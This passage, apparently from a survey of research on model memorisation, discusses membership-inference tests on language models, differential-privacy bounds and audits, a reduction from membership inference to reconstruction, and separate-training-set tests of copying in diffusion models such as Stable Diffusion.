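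The objection is still partly right. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often label close neighbours of a training item as members too. A positive result for the letter may therefore mean that the developer used a near-copy, such as a version quoted in a reply. An attacker who already has the whole letter learns only that the developer used it, though that could matter a great deal to a novelist, or to a patient if all the letters came from a psychiatric clinic. The objection applies fully to short, ordinary records, such as "Man, 62, type 2 diabetes", which thousands of people share.

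### Judging a reconstructed item

A membership test has a threshold for deciding whether an item was in the training data, but Domingo-Ferrer argues that an outsider who reconstructs an item has "no objective criterion" for deciding this. A realistic picture recovered from a model, for instance, may not have been in the training data.

For census tables this is sometimes wrong, because a block with only one possible solution proves that its rebuilt records are in the swapped file. For text, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, offer a statistical criterion. Suppose a model reproduces a text that its owner chose beforehand. If the owner tried |*P*| prompts, and |*U*| continuations were plausible and about equally likely, then

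false-positive rate ≲ |*P*| / |*U*|.

If each of 50 tokens has two plausible options, there are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible continuations. Across 1,000 prompts, the chance of an accidental match is about one in a trillion. By the same reasoning, completing a counting sequence is not evidence of memorisation, since "1 2 3 4" has only one likely continuation. Nobody can count the plausible continuations of a real prompt, so the estimate is rough, but for long prose even a large error in the count would leave an accidental match very unlikely.

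Memorised records are harder to tell from plausible guesses when an outsider does not have the original to compare. If a model completes a patient's name with a common diagnosis, nothing in the output shows whether the diagnosis is real. But if the model gives one telephone number out of a billion a much higher probability than the rest, this suggests that the number was in some training text. The outsider still cannot be sure that it belongs to the patient.

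Domingo-Ferrer also argues that an attacker cannot find an item by trying every possibility if it contains 64 bits of information or more. This limit applies to attackers who have to make their own guesses. A generative model supplies the guesses one token at a time, which is how researchers recovered whole chapters of novels, even though a chapter contains far more than 64 bits.

### Membership tests on language models

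Researchers usually summarise a membership test by the probability that it scores a random member above a random non-member, which is 50% for guessing. Several early tests on large language models reached about 80%. In 2024, Duan and colleagues found that such tests often barely beat guessing when the members and non-members came from the same source.

Earlier experiments had mostly used texts from before the end of training as members and newer texts as non-members. The two groups differed in date, subject and style. Das and colleagues showed in 2024 that simple programs with no access to the language model could separate the groups better than the best published attacks. Much of the attacks' apparent success therefore did not come from detecting what a model had retained.

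These tests were weak and trained no comparison models, so they left open whether stronger tests would work. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and used LiRA. Each training set was a random half of a larger pool of web text, so members and non-members came from the same population. For models that trained once on a typical amount of data for their size, the test ranked members above non-members 55% to 70% of the time. Repetition made members easier to identify. For one small model, the rate rose from 62% to 74% when it trained twice on half the data instead of once on all of it.

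Hayes and colleagues also examined the 1,000 texts that the test ranked highest for one model. Of these, 713 were in the training data, but the model would hardly ever reproduce any of them. It would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of producing even the easiest one once. A membership test can evidently detect that a text slightly influenced a model that almost never reproduces it, so a positive result is poor evidence that anyone could extract the text.

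*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports the cleanest experiment so far. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues repeated the last stage of training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with one billion parameters. They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, matched on source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to include in the training data. The developer's model provided a near-perfect comparison because it was trained on the same data in the same order, apart from the replaced passages.

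When a document was inserted once, it gained more probability than its partner outside the training data in 85% of pairs. The gain was small, averaging about 2% per token, and varied widely between documents. The table shows how the choice of comparison model affected the test. Its last column gives the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting that the developer had used the collection, at a 5% false-positive rate.

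| Comparison model | Member ranked above non-member | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| None (best such test) | 56.6% | not given |
| Same model before the final stage | 60.3% | 87 |
| Model retrained in a different order | 74.5% | 14 |
| Developer's model, same order | 76.7% | 13 |

Even with the best comparison model, the test found only 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. If 0.2% of candidates were members, more than 99% of the documents it flagged would be false alarms. Testing a whole collection is much easier because chance differences between documents average out. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each source, the test found 52% of short, formulaic posts from a question-and-answer site, compared with 5.5% of full scientific papers. The share of papers found rose from 6% for those with one copy in the training data to 79% for those with eight, although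 there were only about 100 pairs at each number of copies above one.

Held-out scientific papers, which Banaei and colleagues had never inserted into the training data, also became more probable because the model had trained on similar papers. This shared gain in log-probability was 0.042 per token, while training on a particular paper added only 0.023. Someone who compared the two models only on an inserted paper would have attributed the whole increase to memorisation, when nearly two thirds of it was generalisation.

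### Proving that a developer used a text

In a lawsuit, the owner of a text has to show that a false accusation would be unlikely. Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that a membership test on ordinary text cannot provide that evidence for a commercial model. The relevant false-positive rate is how often the test would flag the text if the developer had trained the same model without it. Outsiders cannot measure that rate because they don't know the rest of the training data and cannot afford to retrain the model.

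Testing a model on other unseen texts is an imperfect substitute for testing models trained without the record. Suppose that half of all models trained without a certain article would happen to predict it well, while none would predict other unseen articles well. The true false-positive rate for this article is 50%, but a tester who tried only the other articles would estimate it at zero. Newer articles also differ in date, and using matched unseen passages reduces this problem but cannot entirely remove it. Articles from just before and just after the end of training are more alike, but they help only owners who published at that time, and the developer may have collected that source months earlier.

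Using unpublished drafts as non-members can bias a membership test, even though they share the author, subject and date of the published text, because the model may have learned from what other people wrote about the published version. Zhang, Das and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary history of *Harry Potter*, in which J.K. Rowling drew the hero's name at random and might equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on reviews and encyclopedia articles, but on no part of the books, would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne".

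A text that the owner chooses at random before publication avoids these problems. A newspaper could draw a nine-digit number from the billion possibilities and hide it in an article's web page. Later it ranks all the possible numbers by the probability the model gives them. If the developer did not train on the page, the model is independent of the draw, and the newspaper's number is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The chance that it is among the top *k* is therefore at most

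*k* / 1,000,000,000.

A place in the top 1,000 has a false-positive rate of one in a million, whatever the rest of the training data contained.

Survey statisticians use randomisation for the same reason. An agency that draws its respondents at random can calculate the chance of an unrepresentative sample, but one that relies on volunteers has to assume that they resemble everyone else. Comparing an old article with new ones requires a similar assumption, while testing for the hidden number requires only that the newspaper drew it at random.

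The number must also have no influence on what other people write, so it should look meaningless and be hard for readers to notice. The method cannot help with texts that are already public, and a developer could remove hidden text before training. If the number appears only once, its trace may be too faint to detect. The owner would then miss the use of the article but would not falsely accuse the developer. Owners can also watermark a text by slightly favouring certain words, which spreads a random signal through it.

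Domingo-Ferrer notes that random strings are unusual and so probably easier to detect than ordinary records, which makes the privacy risk look worse than it is. This is a good reason not to use them to estimate how many patients a model exposes, but it doesn't weaken them as proof that a developer used a page.

### The limit set by differential privacy

A developer can also limit every membership test in advance by training with differential privacy. A positive test result is one of the outcomes whose probability the definition limits, so

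share of members found ≤ exp(ε) × false-positive rate + δ.

Here δ is a small extra allowance that the usual method of training neural networks with differential privacy requires. With ε = 1, δ = 0 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a test can find at most

2.718 × 0.1% ≈ 0.27%

of members. This holds for any test, including ones that nobody has invented yet. If 1% of candidates are members, a positive result from such a test is right less than 3% of the time.

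An audit uses the inequality in reverse. The auditor trains models with and without a chosen item, runs the strongest available test and calculates

ε ≥ log[(share of members found − δ) / false-positive rate].

Suppose a developer promises ε = 1 with δ = 0, but an auditor finds 5% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Then ε must be at least log 50, or about 3.9, so the promise is false if the auditor ran enough trials to rule out chance. Hafner and Sun list programming errors that could cause this, such as adding too little noise or failing to limit each record's influence separately.

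Audits of this kind can show that a guarantee is broken but cannot prove that it holds, because an audit may find little leakage only because its test was weak. Hafner and Sun nevertheless recommend them to agencies as a routine check on software. One method needs only two training runs, and its results do not depend on the agency's data. The auditor can pick an extreme artificial record, so a large leak in an audit does not show that an ordinary respondent faces the same risk.

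### From membership tests to reconstruction

Membership inference tests whether an item the attacker already has was in the training data, while reconstruction means producing a training item. An attacker with a list of every possible item could reconstruct training items by running the membership test on each one. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (Levi and Dagan, November 2026) proves how accurate the test must be for this to work.

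Let *n* be the number of training items and δ a small probability of failure (not the δ of differential privacy). The attacker lists *n*²/δ candidates, from which the training items were drawn at random. Suppose the test detects on average at least a share *q* of the training items, where *q* is much larger than δ, and its false-positive rate for every candidate is at most of the order of δ²/*n*². If the attacker tests the whole list, then with probability at least 1 minus a constant multiple of δ, every item the test flags is a training item. The expected number of training items recovered is at least proportional to *q* × *n*.

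The proof multiplies the length of the list by the false-positive rate:

(*n*²/δ) × (δ²/*n*²) = δ.

This is the expected number of false alarms, up to a constant. The list is also long enough that a candidate seldom enters the training data twice, so nearly all the items found are different.

With 1,000 training items and δ = 0.01, the list has 100 million candidates and the false-positive rate must be about one in ten billion. If the test finds 10% of members, the attacker recovers about 100 training items and expects 0.01 false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, those 100 items would be mixed in with about 100,000 false alarms.

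The theorem applies to any learning method, but it assumes an attacker with unusual advantages, who designs the population the data come from, knows its exact settings and has the complete list of candidates. Levi and Dagan also show how to avoid searching an impossibly long list in a class of simpler learning problems, where the function to minimise is convex, meaning bowl-shaped. For these problems, if a method learns accurately from every population using about as little data as the task allows, an attacker can reconstruct training data from it on some specially built population. This second result does not cover neural networks, and neither result implies that a particular model trained on particular data is vulnerable.

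No published test on language models comes close to the accuracy the theorem requires. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the standard comparison found 0.19% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and the theorem needs a false-positive rate millions of times lower. Differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 0 rules out such a test, because at a false-positive rate of one in ten billion, the test could find fewer than three in every ten billion members.

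## Image models trained on separate sets of pictures

Researchers can test a whole model for memorisation without choosing a training item first. They train two models on sets of pictures that don't overlap, then check whether both produce the same new images. This works well with diffusion models, the kind behind many image generators, because both models can start from the same random noise.

### From noise to an image

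Each step of training a diffusion model has three parts.

1. The program adds random noise of a chosen strength to a training picture.
2. A neural network estimates the original picture from the noisy one.
3. The program adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the squared error of the estimate.

To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise. The network estimates what the image might look like without noise, and the program moves the noisy image a small way towards that estimate. It usually then adds a little fresh noise. The program repeats these steps, often hundreds of times, as the overall noise level falls.

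Many pictures could lie behind a very noisy image, and the estimate with the lowest expected squared error is their weighted average. A network that fitted its training objective perfectly would treat the training pictures *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ as the only possibilities. For a noisy image *y* with noise of strength σ, its estimate would be

*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ, with *w*ᵢ proportional to exp(−‖*y* − *x*ᵢ‖² / 2σ²).

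Suppose the squared distance from *y* is 4 less to picture A than to picture B. When σ is 10, A has only 1.02 times the weight of B, so the estimate blurs the two together. When σ is 0.5, A has about 3,000 times the weight. As the noise fades, the estimate settles on a single training picture, and the output is a copy. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues note in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) that a model that fits its objective perfectly always ends up copying unless the number of training pictures grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Diffusion models can produce new images only because they fit their objective imperfectly.

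### Two models with no picture in common

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues trained pairs of models on separate sets of celebrity photographs, reduced to 80 × 80 pixels. They then generated an image from each model, using the same noise for both.

| Pictures in each set | What the two models produced |
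|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Near-copies of pictures from their own sets |
| 1,000 | Distorted versions of pictures from their own sets |
| 100,000 | Nearly the same new face |

They compared images by cosine similarity,

*x* · *y* / (‖*x*‖ ‖*y*‖),

which is 1 for identical pictures. As the sets grew, the two models' outputs became more similar to each other and less similar to the closest training picture.

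If the first model produced a face because it had memorised one photograph, the second model, which never trained on that photograph, would be unlikely to produce the same face. Agreement between the models therefore suggests that they learned something common to both training sets. The comparison resembles retraining a model without a single item, except that it replaces the entire training set.

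The number of pictures needed varies. For bedrooms at 32 × 32 pixels, 20,000 in each set were enough. Models trained on 100 larger bedroom pictures combined patches from several of them, so comparing an output with only its closest training picture would understate the copying.

### Other reasons for two models to agree

If the same photograph were in both sets, both models could memorise it and produce it from the same noise. Kadkhodaie and colleagues reduced this risk by removing pictures with a similarity above 0.95 before training. Comparing outputs with the training pictures is a second safeguard, because a face that both models had memorised would closely match a picture in each set.

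The models could also agree because their shared network design biases what they learn. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found such a bias when they trained a network on pictures of plain disks that varied in only five ways. The network also preserved wave-like patterns along the edges and across the background, which the best possible method would have discarded. Two networks of this design could therefore agree on details that neither set of pictures supports. That would be a reason to doubt that they had learned the true distribution of pictures, but it would not mean they had memorised any.

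Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, trained each of two architectures, a convolutional network and a transformer, on separate sets of 30,000 faces. The models' outputs were similar across training sets and architectures. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) reports the wave-like bias in convolutional networks but apparently not in transformers, so this bias alone is unlikely to explain the similarity.

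Much of the agreement comes from two simple statistics, the average picture and the way pairs of pixels vary together. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan built a predictor that used only these statistics, and it predicted much of what the neural networks produced from a given noise pattern. The statistics are almost the same in any two large random sets of faces, so they are regularities, but agreement on them reveals little about finer details. When the researchers divided the pictures so that the statistics differed, the models agreed much less. Disagreement is therefore evidence of memorisation only if both sets come from the same population.

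Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026), in *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, point out that the original experiment gave both models the same fresh noise at every step as well as the same starting noise. Using the original models, they found an average similarity of 0.91 when the models shared the later noise and 0.02 when they did not. Sharing the starting noise made little difference. This result doesn't undermine the original conclusion, because a fair comparison has to hold all the random choices fixed. However, two models that agree in this test would still produce different faces in ordinary use, when they don't share noise.

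Even with 100,000 pictures in each set, the agreement was imperfect. Kadkhodaie and colleagues show a case where the two models diverged about halfway through and ended with different faces. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) also finds that models trained on separate sets of this size diverge when they remove faint noise from nearly finished images. The final details may therefore depend on the training set even when the overall face does not.

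### When copies appear during training

Bonnaire and colleagues trained models on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale faces of 32 × 32 pixels and checked their outputs throughout training. In their main experiments, the models began to produce good images after about 100,000 training steps, however many pictures they had. Copies appeared later, after a number of steps roughly proportional to the size of the training set:

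steps before copying ≈ 300 × number of training pictures.

With 10,000 pictures, copying would start after about 3 million steps, leaving a long period in which a developer could stop training and have good images without copies. With fewer than about 330 pictures, copying would start before the images were good. One model trained on 1,024 faces produced no detected copies after 190,000 steps, but 47.2% of its outputs were copies after 1.62 million steps.

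Bonnaire and colleagues found that copying still began later in larger sets when they used every picture at every step, so that after a given number of steps all the models had seen each of their pictures equally often. This ruled out the explanation that copying is delayed because a model trained on more pictures sees each one less often. They attribute the delay to the shape of the perfect solution, which has to change sharply around each training picture. Networks learn smooth functions first and take longer to fit these sharp changes when there are more pictures.

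The figure of 300 applies to one small network and one training method. Wider networks reached both stages sooner, as did models trained with Adam, a more common method. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) found a similar pattern in small colour photographs. Of 500 images from a model trained on 200 photographs, 401 were copies. With 1,000 photographs, there were 2 copies in one run and 6 in another, but 24 when training lasted three times as long.

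Training time may also explain why Emmerling and colleagues found agreement between models trained on only 500 butterfly pictures each. They trained the models for 50 passes through the data, compared with 1,000 in Kadkhodaie and colleagues' experiment, so the models may not have trained long enough to begin copying.

Some memorisation occurs even during the period without copies. In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) repeated the separate-sets test throughout training, with 1,024 faces in each set. The two models' outputs at first became more alike, then began to diverge while performance on unseen pictures was still improving. By the time developers would usually stop training, the two models' outputs could differ noticeably and share features with faces in the set each model was trained on. Yet the usual test for copies flagged fewer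 than one output in a thousand. Stopping at the usual point therefore prevents most near-copies, but particular training pictures still have some influence on the outputs.

### How close two pictures must be

A generated image rarely matches a training picture in every pixel, so a tester has to decide how much difference to allow. The usual test in the experiments on faces compares the distance to the closest training picture, *d*₁, with the distance to the second closest, *d*₂, and counts a copy if

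*d*₁ / *d*₂ < 1/3.

If an output is at distance 2 from one photograph and 20 from the next closest, the ratio is 0.1 and the output counts as a copy. But if the training set also has a slightly cropped version of the photograph at distance 2.5, the ratio rises to 0.8 and the same output no longer counts as a copy. *Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching* (2026) removes near-duplicates before using a test of this kind for this reason.

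Larger studies often score the similarity of each pair of images with SSCD, a neural network designed to detect copied images. A common threshold is 0.5, but no single value suits every collection. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) raised its threshold from 0.6 to 0.85 because all embryo pictures look alike.

A looser similarity threshold finds more copies but also admits more accidental matches. The same score can mean different things in different collections. A similarity of 0.5 may indicate a copy among holiday photographs but be normal among images of embryos. A tester therefore needs to know how often images meet the threshold without copying. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) sets its threshold at the 99th percentile of the similarity between human artworks in the same style. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026)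 uses held-out photographs as a baseline. Their average similarity to the closest training picture was 0.890, compared with 0.850 for generated images, so the generated images were on average no closer to the training data than unseen photographs were.

Majhi and Bagchi turn this comparison into a formal test. They measure how much closer a model's outputs are to its training pictures than to held-out ones, then randomly relabel which pictures are which and measure again. If *b* of *B* random relabellings give a difference at least as large as the real one, the *p*-value is

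(1 + *b*) / (1 + *B*).

With 199 relabellings, the smallest possible p-value is 1/200. On 24 generators that produced almost no copies, a version of the test that counted which kind of picture was closest, at any distance, gave a positive result for seven, while a version that counted only near-copies gave none. Those seven models did depend on their training pictures, so the positive results were correct, but a tester looking for copies would have misread them.

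### Copies in Stable Diffusion

Researchers first found copying in large image generators by searching the training data for pictures that resembled the outputs. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that Somepalli and colleagues used this approach in 2022 to show that Stable Diffusion could replicate training content. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues targeted captions of heavily duplicated pictures, and also recovered 1,280 training pictures from models trained on a standard set of small photographs. These studies showed that copying happens, but they relied on searchable training data and a chosen standard of similarity.

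Majhi and Bagchi show how much that standard matters. They generated 1,826 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4 from prompts known to trigger 61 memorised pictures. For comparison, they used captions of training pictures that the model had not memorised.

| Rule for counting a picture as copied | Pictures counted, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| At least one output is nearly identical pixel by pixel | 5 |
| Median similarity is unusually high compared with the controls | 36 |
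| At least one output has a similarity above 0.5 | 39 |
| Highest similarity is unusually high compared with the controls | about 46 |

The model mostly copied layout, which a pixel comparison misses. The median detects pictures the model usually copies, while the maximum also detects those it copies occasionally.

Majhi and Bagchi first tested for memorisation by checking whether an output was closer to its own source picture than to random pictures. This wrongly flagged 596 of 2,365 controls, because a caption describes its picture, so any competent generator will produce something similar from it. A better baseline is how closely other outputs resemble their own source pictures when the model has not memorised those pictures.

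The second version of Stable Diffusion produces exact copies of training pictures less often than the first, and researchers explain this differently. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) links the improvement to the removal of duplicates from the training data. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, point to a change in how version 2.1 fills the unused space after a short prompt. They found that changing this filler in version 1.4 suppressed copying without retraining, which is good evidence that the filler matters. Because version 1.4's parameters were unchanged, they still held the pictures after the copies stopped appearing.

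The second version still copies templates, which are layouts shared by many training pictures. Majhi and Bagchi's test found no copying when they compared this version's outputs with the source picture for each prompt, but it flagged 189 of 197 prompts when they compared the outputs with all the candidate pictures. A template may not depend on any one picture, so removing a single source might have no effect.

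These results cover older generators. Kim and No wrote in 2026 that nobody had yet systematically examined newer ones such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX for memorisation.

### One rare picture in a large set

Suppose a hospital trains a model on 100,000 skin photographs, one of which shows a patient's unusual birthmark. The model reproduces this photograph once in every 100,000 images. Someone who generates 10,000 images has only a

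1 − (1 − 1/100,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10%

chance of seeing it. The copy would also lower the average similarity between this model and one trained on other patients by at most about 0.00001 if they otherwise agreed almost perfectly. Even if a tester found no copies among 10,000 images, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03%, at 95% confidence.

A prompt can make a rare copy much more likely. The face models in the separate-sets experiments took no prompts, and *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* reports that such models copy much less often than those that respond to text. If the hospital's model accepted descriptions, typing the patient's age and the shape of the birthmark might produce the photograph in a few attempts. Feldman's argument about rare cases also suggests that an unusual picture may be among those the model benefits most from memorising.

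The hospital could use the same pair of models to test whether this photograph was memorised. It would make many noisy copies of the photograph and measure how well each model restored them. If the model trained on the photograph restored the exact birthmark and the other model produced ordinary skin, that would be strong evidence of memorisation. A small difference would be inconclusive, because two training runs differ by chance.

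*What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) avoids retraining by building the model from separable parts. A shared base model works with one component for each source, such as an artist's portfolio, and each component trains only on its own source. Leaving out a component gives exactly the images the model would have produced if the developer had rebuilt it without that source. The hospital could make each patient a source, but it would need a component for every patient, each trained on perhaps a single photograph.
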